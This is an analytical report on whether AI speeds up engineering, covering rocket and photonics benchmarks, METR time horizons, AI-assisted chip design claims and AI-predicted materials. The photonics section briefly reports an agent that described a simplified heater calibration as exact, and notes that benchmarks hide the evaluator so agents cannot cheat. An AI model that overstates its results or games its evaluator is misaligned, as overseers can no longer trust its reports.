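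The best models did better when they revised one design than when they produced ten separate ones, which suggests that they learned from the feedback. However, Simonds reports the best of three runs for revision, which gave the models about three times as many chances to produce a good design that way.

Simonds then trained a small model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score highly. The model proposed rockets in batches of 64 and learned from RocketPy's results. After training, it beat the expert and all the larger models, and its simulated rockets landed within 12 metres of the target. Such training is practical only when a simulator can score huge numbers of designs with little computation.

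But RocketPy is not accurate to within 12 metres. Its predictions of peak height have differed from real flights by up to 2%, or about 60 metres for a flight to 10,000 feet, and nobody can exactly forecast the wind at a real launch. The trained model learned to score well in RocketPy, but only real launches could show whether its rockets are better than the expert's.

### Optical chips

*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer systems on photonics, the engineering of devices that guide and process light. In one task, the AI must design a chip that separates light into four channels by wavelength, using tiny rings tuned by electric heaters. Heat from one ring disturbs its neighbours, and separating the channels more cleanly can take more power, so the AI has to balance optical, thermal and electrical effects.

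In 16 of the benchmark's 26 tasks, the AI receives only a specification and has to find its own design. In the other 10, it receives a published paper about a device and tries to match or beat the reported performance. The AI systems worked as agents that could write code, run engineering software and decide what to do next. They had about two hours per task and a limited number of trial evaluations.

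A final design first has to pass checks that it obeys the factory's layout rules, connects its parts correctly and stays within limits such as temperature. It then passes the task if it achieves at least 95% of every performance target. A separate score measures how good the design is:

S = 1/(1 + J/c)

J is a quantity to minimize, such as lost light, and c is a reference value. For the ten published devices, c is the original device's J, so a design that matches it scores 0.5. A design that fails the checks scores zero.

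| AI model | Average score | Valid designs, out of 16 open tasks | Tasks passed, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.47 | 16 | 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.40 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.40 | 14 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra passed only two of the 16 open tasks, although all its designs for them were valid. On the ten published-device tasks, every agent produced valid designs, but none passed more than three. Astra's average score on these ten was 0.42, which on a single task would correspond to a J about 1.4 times that of the published device.

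No engineers attempted the tasks under the same conditions. Experts built a reference design for each open task to prove that a valid solution exists, but that design only had to pass the checks. The pass rate may therefore be low partly because some targets are too hard for even a specialist to meet in two hours. The published devices are a firmer comparison, though the research groups behind them had no two-hour limit.

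Weaker models mostly failed the basic checks. Across all 11 combinations of model and software tested, 40% of the designs for the open tasks were invalid. Some agents used feedback badly. One found a sign error in its calculation and worked out the correction, but kept using the uncorrected version. Astra was much better at recovering from mistakes. The checks flagged problems in 148 of its trial designs, but all 16 of its final designs were valid.

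The reason good agents missed the targets is less clear. Momeni and colleagues had another AI model review 24 attempts that failed to beat a published device, and in 21 it found no mistakes other than breaches of the instructions. Those agents seem to have worked competently but still produced inferior designs.

More attempts helped only a little. With twice the time and 50% more evaluations, one of the weaker models raised its score on the open tasks from 0.10 to 0.15, but it still produced no valid design for ten of the 16. Astra had reached 0.47 on the open tasks after 20 evaluations and finished at 0.51.

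Better models helped much more. On the open tasks, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and Astra scored 0.51, though the number of tasks passed rose only from one to two. A pass requires meeting every target at once, so a model can improve a great deal before its pass rate rises, and the rate may then rise quickly.

Other benchmarks cover more ordinary engineering. *SimuVerity* (2026) has 101 tasks across ten fields, in which agents turn a written requirement into a working model in Simulink, a program that engineers use to design control systems. The benchmark then simulates each model in different scenarios to test whether it meets the requirement. *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part* (Keil, 2026), an article from the venture capital firm a16z, points to benchmarks for CAD and electronics, including CAD Arena, EE Bench and Keil's own LuxoBench, in which AI models help build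 a desk lamp.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

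chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If that continued, horizons would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, in a little under two years.

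The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. This gives a rough estimate of s, the speed-up of the accelerated stage in Amdahl's formula, but it comes mostly from software tasks and excludes those the AI fails.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for long tasks, because few people have been paid to finish them. Of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set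 that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily beyond that. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't affect the recent growth, which has all been in longer tasks.

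METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared how much two AI models speed people up. Participants were randomly assigned one of the models and had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study had no group working without AI, so it measures the gain from a better model rather than from AI as a whole.

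A similar experiment could randomly assign engineers to design a pump with or without AI, then build and test every pump. The physical tests would reveal mistakes that a simulator misses and a software trial can't capture. The experiment would cost far more than a software trial, because each participant's work would need materials, machining and time on a test rig.

### From software to hardware

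The research organization Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI ability is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. It warned that AI progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks without such checks.

AI models also did poorly on a task that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Engineers make similar judgements when they decide what a product should do or which experiment is worth running.

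METR has found similar exponential growth outside software, although the horizons differ widely between fields. The photonics scores are consistent with this, since Astra is good enough at software to run the design tools and respond to their errors but still misses most of the performance targets. The 27-hour horizon can't be compared directly with the two-hour limit in photonics, because the horizon measures how long a person would take and the limit is how long the AI had.

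How well AI's progress in software carries over to engineering design probably depends more on how quickly and reliably a computer can score a design than on whether the product is physical. Digital circuits, including the processor cores on which OpenAI has tested its models, are close to software in this respect. Rocket trajectories and optical chips also have good simulators, so the kind of training Simonds used could plausibly produce rapid gains there. It would work less well for making a turbine seal last longer in dusty air, because no simulator can yet reliably predict the seal's life.

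Even in software, success on well-defined tasks overstates what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's time horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR figures from another index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, a gap that large suggests that messy requirements and missing background information matter a great deal.

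### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark task needs an exact specification. One photonics task, for example, requires a bend that transmits at least 96% of the light at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. A customer is more likely to ask for a drone that is quiet and easy to repair, and engineers then have to work out how quiet, who will repair it and what the customer would give up in exchange. If they get the specification wrong, a design can meet it and still fail.

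Simulated designs can also require parts that nobody can get. Simonds avoided this by limiting the rockets to commercial motors and materials, but a list of commercial parts doesn't show whether a supplier has run out or needs nine months to deliver. An AI system with access to suppliers' stock records could design around some shortages if the records are accurate.

Assembly causes errors that don't appear in any single part. Suppose a machine contains a stack of ten plates, each up to 0.1 millimetres too thick or too thin. If the errors are independent, the stack will usually be within about 0.3 millimetres of its intended height. If one worn tool makes every plate too thick, the error can reach a millimetre, and the stack may not fit even though every plate passed inspection. A simulator can include this variation only if someone has measured how the factory's errors are related.

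Momeni and colleagues test some designs under as many as 12 combinations of manufacturing conditions, which penalizes designs that work only when the factory makes them perfectly. They also keep the evaluator where agents can't inspect or change it, and rebuild every final design before scoring it. These precautions prevent cheating, but the trial evaluations and the final score rely on the same kind of physical model. If that model overestimates how well a certain shape performs, the agent will move towards that shape and the final evaluation will reward it.

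Using several simulators helps only if their errors differ. When k simulators each score a design and the AI uses the average,

variance of the error = shared part + independent part / k

Using more simulators reduces the independent part of the error but not the shared part. Two programs from different companies may use the same simplified equations for turbulence, or the same wrong figure for how a material behaves at high temperature.

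The risk is greater when the AI also sets up the simulation. In one photonics task, Gemini 4 Argon calibrated its heaters as if each worked in isolation and described the result as exact. The benchmark's evaluator modelled all 30 heat sources together, including the heat that spreads between them. If the agent had also written the evaluator, it could have left out the same effect, and the design would have passed. A physical measurement can reveal such errors because it doesn't depend on the designer's assumptions, but each measurement adds a slow step to the design loop.

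## Company reports of AI-designed chips and machines

Several companies and NASA have built objects from computer-generated designs, including rocket engines, a satellite antenna and a chip that runs language models. They claim to have sped up the design step by factors ranging from less than two to several hundred, and the largest claims have the least evidence. None of these projects has been shown to deliver a finished product to its users ten times sooner.

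### Rewriting circuits

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes how its models improved circuits in Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip for running language models, and in an upcoming flagship graphics processor (GPU) from the chip maker AMD.

Engineers describe a digital circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies the values the chip stores at each tick of its clock and what it calculates between ticks. Other software then turns the code into logic gates. It can simplify the calculation between two storage points, but it is limited by where the engineer put them. A language model that rewrites the RTL can move the storage points, merge two steps into one, or let two operations share the same hardware.

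雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, a Chinese trade article, illustrates this with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and adds up the products. Adding the products one after another takes 15 steps. If the circuit instead adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, it still does 15 additions but needs only four rounds. The designer also has to choose which rounds' sums to store. Storing sums more often allows a faster clock but uses more area and power.

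Any such change can break the circuit. In the AMD project, the model rewrote the RTL, and tools from Synopsys, which makes chip design software, checked that each block still behaved as before and estimated its PPA (power, performance and area). When the storage points move, the tools can't simply compare the stored values, because the new circuit holds different ones. The usual solution is to define which states of the new circuit correspond to which states of the old one, and then prove that

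- the two starting states correspond;
- from any two corresponding states, the same input produces the same output;
- that input also leads to another pair of corresponding states.

It follows by induction that the two circuits give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. This proof is much stronger than a simulation, which covers only the cases somebody chose to run. On a large circuit, however, the proof may never finish, and engineers then don't learn whether the circuits match. OpenAI has not published exactly which checks it ran.

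Ordinary tests can miss serious errors. When one part of a chip pauses while another keeps sending it data, a storage stage that looks redundant may be holding a result that the paused part hasn't collected yet. If the model removes that stage, the circuit works until a pause coincides with a new request, and then it loses data.

These proofs work well for incremental innovation, because an AI system can try many versions of a known circuit and discard any that behave differently from the original. They are less useful for a new kind of chip, which has no older circuit to compare with.

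### What OpenAI and AMD measured

In Jalapeño, the model made one multiplier about 15% smaller and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one. It also made an adder 15% smaller without changing its delay. OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit, which does many multiplications at once. These figures exclude memory. If the matrix unit's logic cells would otherwise have filled a third of the chip, a 10% saving would free about 3% of the chip.

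Jalapeño has been manufactured, so the rewritten circuits have passed a physical test. The area savings are still estimates from design software, because OpenAI presumably never manufactured the earlier versions used for comparison.

OpenAI reports PPA (power, performance and area) gains of up to 14% on AMD GPU circuits that engineers had refined for years. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to the factory and plans to use others in later versions. It has also confirmed single-digit gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU. None of these gains was measured on finished chips.

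The 14% gain applies to particular circuits, although the headline of Ferreira's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (2026) makes it sound like a gain for the entire chip. OpenAI has not said how the 14% divides between power, speed and area. Even a 14% gain for the entire chip would amount to about five months of progress at the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues estimate for integrated circuits.

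OpenAI also says that the two companies made about a year's engineering progress in less than five months. That would be a speed-up of at least 2.4 times for this kind of circuit work. The year is an estimate, because nobody did the same work without AI, although AMD can at least base it on how quickly its engineers improved earlier versions.

For a more controlled test, OpenAI used two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, the model received the existing RTL and tried to make the processor faster. In the other, it received only a written specification and a template for the connections. A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the original area. The rest earned points for

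speed = instructions completed per clock tick × clock ticks per second

The evaluation measured the first quantity on programs the model hadn't seen and estimated the second with design software. Over 9,881 scored runs, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average of the models OpenAI compared at a similar computing budget.

Models of every generation generally did better when they started from the specification than when they modified the existing design. This is modest evidence that AI can take larger steps when it doesn't have to preserve earlier decisions. However, the specification let the models leave out some features of the original processors, and the area limit let them gain speed by using far more transistors than a manufacturer would probably accept. The test also ended before anyone had laid out the wires, and wiring can slow a circuit considerably.

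### Circuit design in the whole schedule

The Jalapeño chip provides a rough check on how much shorter a whole chip project becomes when design speeds up. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had developed the chip with the chip company Broadcom "from design to production in nine months". In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that initial design to tape-out, which is when a company sends the finished design to the factory, took nine months. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production at that point.

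OpenAI's nine-month development time was half the typical time, according to Roach (2026) in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, which implies that the typical time is about 18 months. It's hard to know how much of the speedup was due to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* calls nine months extremely fast but says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI. Broadcom had already helped Google build several generations of AI chips, and a single-purpose chip is easier to design than a general-purpose one.

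OpenAI's models first worked on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025. The company expected to deploy only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and to have greater capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Getting from early circuit work to large-scale use will therefore take about two years. If conventional design would have added nine months, the project took 24 months instead of 33. On that assumption, designing the chip twice as fast made the whole project about 1.4 times faster.

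The AMD result covers a smaller part of the schedule. Suppose that refining circuits takes 15% of a GPU project and that every other task has to wait for it. Making this step 2.4 times faster would then make the project only 1.1 times faster. The speedup might not save any time, because many of the tasks overlap. Synopsys (2026) describes how AMD started developing software for an earlier GPU well before the factory delivered one, using emulators, which are machines that imitate a chip. AMD may instead get a better GPU on the date it had already planned.

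AI also helped OpenAI after the first chips came back. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get three open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) running well on Jalapeño within two months. The original production plan had not included these models. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. A new chip is of little use until such software exists, so writing it faster may shorten the project more than a smaller matrix unit does.

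### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip has a longer record than OpenAI's work, and researchers have argued about it for years. It works at a later stage of design, when engineers decide where on the chip to put large blocks such as memories. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time and learns from a score for the complete layout:

reward = −(wire length + λ · congestion + γ · density)

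Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the cells are, and λ and γ set the weight of each. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that the system produced layouts in under six hours, a job that took people months. The layouts matched or beat those by Google's engineers on power, performance and area, and Google used the method for its next AI chip.

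The dispute is about which methods AlphaChip should have been compared with. The paper compared it with human layouts and existing placement software, but critics thought that this left out stronger competitors, such as simulated annealing. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout and becomes less and less likely to accept bad ones. A group inside Google argued in a paper that annealing did at least as well as AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the paper, saying that it did not meet the company's standards.

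Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that annealing, a commercial program and human experts usually did better than AlphaChip. They also found that AlphaChip's reward was only loosely related to the quality of the finished layout. If so, extra training could raise the reward without improving the chip.

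Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not pre-trained the system on earlier chips. They also said the group had used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested the system on older chip technology. The missing pre-training is a serious objection, because AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience. But outsiders couldn't run the comparison Google considered fair, because Google had not released a pre-trained model when the group did its tests, and its training data came from its own confidential chips.

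Google kept using AlphaChip, which is better evidence that it works than either side's benchmarks. A company that can buy any layout software would be unlikely to keep using a bad one for its most important chips. By the company's count, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in one 2023 chip and 25 in its 2024 successor, Trillium, where the wires were on average 6.2% shorter than in the engineers' layouts. Google's figures compare AlphaChip only with the company's own engineers, so it may be no better than the best commercial program.

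Cutting months of work to six hours speeds up one step several hundredfold. But if that step used to take two months of a two-year project, the whole project would become only 1.09 times faster. Google announced new generations of these chips in 2017, 2018 and 2021, and then in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The recent ones came closer together, but Google's spending on AI hardware also rose enormously, so the dates can't show how much AlphaChip contributed.

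### Twelve hours at Prometheus

The largest recent claim comes from Prometheus, an AI company that Jeff Bezos runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj. At a conference held by the news outlet Semafor on 17 November 2026, Bezos said that the company's tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours and that the same work would take 10 to 20 people months (Tiarsmith, *Such A Funny Idea*, 2026). 宇航猿's *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same event, adds valves to the list and gives the usual time as six to nine months.

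In calendar time, that makes the design step 365 to about 550 times faster. A speed-up that large is at least plausible for analog chips, which handle continuously varying signals such as radio waves. The circuits are often small and engineers have good simulators for them, but people still do much of the design by hand, so a program could save a lot of human work. The simulators are less reliable about small manufacturing differences between transistors, so a design that works in simulation may still need several rounds of fabrication.

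宇航猿 reports that the company's website has almost no information about its products. Outsiders can't yet check how difficult the specifications were, how much people prepared before the 12 hours began, or whether the results were as good as an experienced team's. Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, is privately testing the tools on two projects, and those tests could eventually provide better evidence.

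Bezos's stated aim is a far smaller speedup than the 12-hour figure represents. In June, he said he wanted to make the "dream-build loop" at least ten times faster, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). That loop includes prototyping, which Prometheus also hopes to speed up. If an analog chip takes 18 months to develop and nine of those months go to design, cutting the design time to 12 hours only makes development about twice as fast. To make it ten times faster, the other nine months would also have to shrink to less than two.

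Bezos also told the conference that nobody learns engineering by reading, and that six great physicists locked in a room probably couldn't build a toaster oven. If he is right, Prometheus will need data from building and testing things, and new data takes time to collect. FutureParty reports that the company hopes to improve "practically any device", including cars, jet engines and spaceships. Most of these involve far more physical testing than an analog chip does.

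### Rocket engines from a program

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has publicly gone further than Prometheus by building and firing rocket engines designed by its software, Noyron. Unlike a language model, Noyron uses rules and physics that engineers write down for a type of machine, such as how thick a chamber wall must be and how to route cooling channels around it. Someone then enters requirements such as thrust and propellants, and Noyron generates the complete shape for a 3D printer.

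In June 2024, LEAP 71 fired its first engine at a test site in England. The copper engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, and its longest run lasted 12 seconds. The company said manufacturing began less than two weeks after it settled the specification. In December, it fired an aerospike engine with the same thrust. An aerospike guides the exhaust along a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle, so the spike is hard to keep from melting.

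These tests show that a program can produce a working engine without a person drawing each part, and can produce a very different one from many of the same rules. They don't establish a speed-up, because no conventional team designed the same engines for comparison. University teams have built and fired engines of similar size. The two-week figure also excludes the time people spent writing Noyron, although the company can reuse that work for every later engine.

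A short firing is only an early step in developing a rocket engine. SpaceX's Merlin has about 170 times the thrust of LEAP 71's test engine, runs for more than two minutes on a launch and then has to work again on the next one. Cracks from repeated heating may appear only after many firings. LEAP 71 feeds its test results back into Noyron, so a lesson from one engine can improve all later designs. That could reduce the number of engines the company has to build, but it would still have to test-fire the early ones.

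### NASA's evolved designs

NASA tried a similar approach in the early 2000s, when engineers at its Ames Research Center needed a small antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission with three miniature satellites. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with many random designs, simulates each one, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. It produced an antenna shaped like an irregularly bent paper clip.

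A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the same mission, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) reports that designing and building the first prototype took about three person-months for the evolved antenna and five for the conventional one, or 1.7 times as much labour. The evolved antenna also performed better in tests.

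The second design took much less time. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the first evolved antenna no longer met the requirements, so the engineers changed the scoring rule and ran the program again. They had a new prototype in about a month. NASA launched the satellites in March 2006 with evolved antennas on board.

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, has used commercial AI software to design metal brackets and frames. An engineer specifies where the part must attach and what forces it must carry, and the software generates a shape that often looks like bone. NASA reported in *NASA Turns to AI to Design Mission Hardware* (2023) that these parts can weigh up to two-thirds less than conventional ones, and that a team can design, analyse and make a prototype in as little as a week. People still have to check the results, because the software sometimes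 makes a part too thin.

Both cases involve a single component with a clear specification and an accurate simulator. A spacecraft has thousands of components, and its schedule rarely depends on one antenna or bracket. The evolved antenna succeeded, but twenty years later most spacecraft still take years to develop.

### What the companies chose to report

The table shows how much the evidence varies.

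| Case | Who measured | Baseline | Stage accelerated | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño circuits | OpenAI | Earlier versions of the circuits | Circuit design | Yes, in finished chips |
| Jalapeño as a whole | OpenAI | Typical time for such chips | First design to tape-out | Yes |
| AMD GPU circuits | OpenAI and AMD, with Synopsys tools | AMD's existing circuits | Circuit design | Some sent to the factory |
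| PicoRV32 and Ibex | OpenAI | The existing processors | Circuit design | Scored in software only |
| AlphaChip | Google, then outside critics | Human layouts and other software | Layout | Yes, in several generations |
| Prometheus | Prometheus | Estimated time for 10 to 20 people | Design | Not disclosed |
| LEAP 71 engines | LEAP 71 | None | Design | Yes, and fired |
| NASA antenna | NASA | A contractor's antenna | Design and prototype | Yes, and flown |
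| NASA structures | NASA | Conventionally designed parts | Design and prototype | Yes |

In almost every row, the organization that did the work also measured the result and decided what to publish. This can be misleading even if the organization is honest. Suppose a company tries AI on 50 circuits, and the gains follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 4%. On average, the best of the 50 will improve by about 14%. The company could truthfully report gains of "up to 14%", even though the typical circuit improved by about 5%. OpenAI's estimates for whole units in Jalapeño are more useful because they include circuits that improved less.

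The choice of measure can make an even bigger difference. In one test with the language model DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño did 1.7 times as much work per unit of rated power as Nvidia's system when both ran at their peak. In the same test, Jalapeño did 104 times as much at the fastest response speed the Nvidia system could reach, where that system could serve very few users. OpenAI put the smaller kind of figure in its main text and the larger kind in an appendix, but a less careful company could have done the opposite.

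SemiAnalysis, whose public benchmark OpenAI used, points out that the test did not include the newest open models, and that Nvidia and AMD have published results for larger models. But ServeTheHome reports that the Nvidia systems predicted several words at a time while Jalapeño predicted one, which should have favoured Nvidia. Neither ratio measures what AI contributed, because a human team could also have designed a chip specialized for language models.

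Some of these gains may already be part of the historical trend. Before the work with OpenAI, AMD reported improvements in power, performance and area from Synopsys tools that use reinforcement learning. A 14% gain from a new tool speeds up progress only if it exceeds what engineers would have gained from their next tools anyway.

The biggest gap in these reports is the lack of failures. OpenAI sells AI models, Synopsys sells design software, and Prometheus has raised $12 billion from investors, so none of them has much reason to describe projects in which AI wasted an engineer's time. A company could provide stronger evidence by listing the circuits it will test before it starts and publishing every result. It could also give a second team the same deadline and the same tools, except for the AI.

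Release dates are harder to cherry-pick than results from a single circuit. OpenAI says a second generation of Jalapeño is deep in development and a third is taking shape. If each reaches large-scale use in much less than the two years expected for the first, and improves as much as a new generation normally does, that would be good evidence of compression in at least one kind of hardware.

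## What happened when AI-proposed materials and proteins were made

If AI's first attempts usually worked, engineers would need fewer product generations. Laboratories can test whether they work by making the materials and proteins that AI systems propose. For some kinds of protein, AI now selects designs well enough that a laboratory can test dozens instead of thousands. However, the claims that AI has saved centuries are based on the number of crystals predicted, and hardly any of those crystals have led to a new and useful material.

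### The 800-year claim

In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced that Google DeepMind's program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, which they called "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

GNoME mostly starts from known crystals and swaps some of their atoms for other elements, which gave more than a billion candidates. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy, and the most promising ones go to a slower physics calculation called density functional theory (DFT). The DFT results then become training data for the next round. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% over six rounds.

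A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds:

decomposition energy = energy of the crystal − energy of the best mixture of competing compounds

The crystal passes if the result is zero or negative. A later discovery can disqualify it, because the test compares it only with known competitors. GNoME's 2.2 million crystals passed against the compounds in earlier databases, but only 381,000 still passed when they were also compared with each other.

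Merchant and Cubuk don't show how they calculated 800 years, but they write that computational methods had found 28,000 materials in the previous decade. At 2,800 a year, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. However, the 28,000 had survived against all known competitors and most of the 2.2 million had not. A fairer comparison uses the 381,000 that had, which gives 136 years.

Even the lower figure compares one computer search with another, and a longer list of candidates does not by itself mean better technology. Suppose that the suitability of stable crystals for some job, such as carrying lithium ions in a battery, follows a bell curve. The best of the 48,000 stable crystals known before GNoME would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of the 421,000 known afterwards would be about 4.7 above it. Having nearly nine times as many crystals would therefore put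 the best one only 11% further above the average, and researchers would still have to find it. The gain could be larger if a few crystals are far better than a bell curve predicts, as the first high-temperature superconductors were.

Laboratories had already made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted by the time the paper came out. These are good evidence that GNoME can predict real compounds, because the chemists worked independently and GNoME had not used their results. But since the chemists made the crystals without GNoME's help, they can't show that it sped anything up.

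### Known crystals under new names

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri checked GNoME's list as experimental chemists. They picked ten of its stable crystals at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known compound. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contained radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few manufacturers could use.

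The most common problem was disorder. In many real crystals, two similar elements share the same positions at random. DFT calculations of this kind need to put a definite atom in each position, and they find the lowest energy at absolute zero. Furnaces are hot, and at temperature T a crystal settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy:

G = E − T·S

E is the energy that DFT calculates, and S is the entropy, which is higher when atoms are mixed at random. If two elements share positions equally, mixing lowers G by k·T·ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt).

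One GNoME crystal, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium in separate positions. The two metals are so alike that they would almost certainly mix across those positions. Mixing lowers the free energy by about 30 meV per atom, averaged over the five atoms in the formula, which probably outweighs any energy gained by keeping the metals apart. The mixed crystal would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. An algorithm can produce a huge number of "new" crystals by ordering the atoms of known mixtures in different ways.

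Microsoft's MatterGen, announced in January 2025, had the same problem. It generates a crystal to suit a requested property instead of filtering a long list. Its developers had one proposal made, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen meant to resist compression. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed their X-ray data and concluded that the sample belonged to a family of mixtures known since the early 1970s. A member of that family was in MatterGen's training data, and it resists compression slightly better than the new sample, at 181 gigapascals against 169. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, treats the case as evidence that disorder is still hard for generative models.

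Researchers have started to address disorder directly. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify predicted crystals that are likely to be disordered, and *Dis-GEN* (2025) introduced a model that generates disordered crystals. Such tools could remove many false discoveries before anyone tries to make the materials.

Follow-up on GNoME's own list has been slow. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared the list with the main database of experimental crystals and found 17 matches that laboratories had recently made. New crystals take time to reach the database, so the true number is probably higher. Machine learning can lead to new crystals, but so far only in small numbers. Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a 2025 search of one class of oxides, led from Singapore, that yielded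 two new crystals.

### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was built to close the gap between predicting crystals and making them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Software trained on published recipes suggests up to five ways of making a target. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Other software identifies the compounds present from the X-ray pattern. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the system uses what it has learned about the reactions to choose another recipe.

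The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day. According to Chemistry World, the originally reported result was 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. The researchers had limited the targets to compounds that can survive in air, avoided rare and toxic elements, and picked compounds whose ingredients were readily available.

Faster software would not have sped up the experiments much. At the team's furnace settings, heating a batch to 1,000 °C and holding it there takes about seven hours, not counting cooling time. People also still had to load the powders and containers, clean sample holders and deal with equipment faults. Eleven targets failed because the reactions were too slow, and the researchers made two of them by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them further.

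Soon after publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London questioned the X-ray analysis. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then examined all 43 claimed products, including the two that had needed human intervention. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none was new. About two-thirds were probably disordered compounds that were already known, and in many other cases a mixture of known substances explained the X-ray pattern better.

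In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team replied that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 compounds, called four inconclusive, and removed one that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

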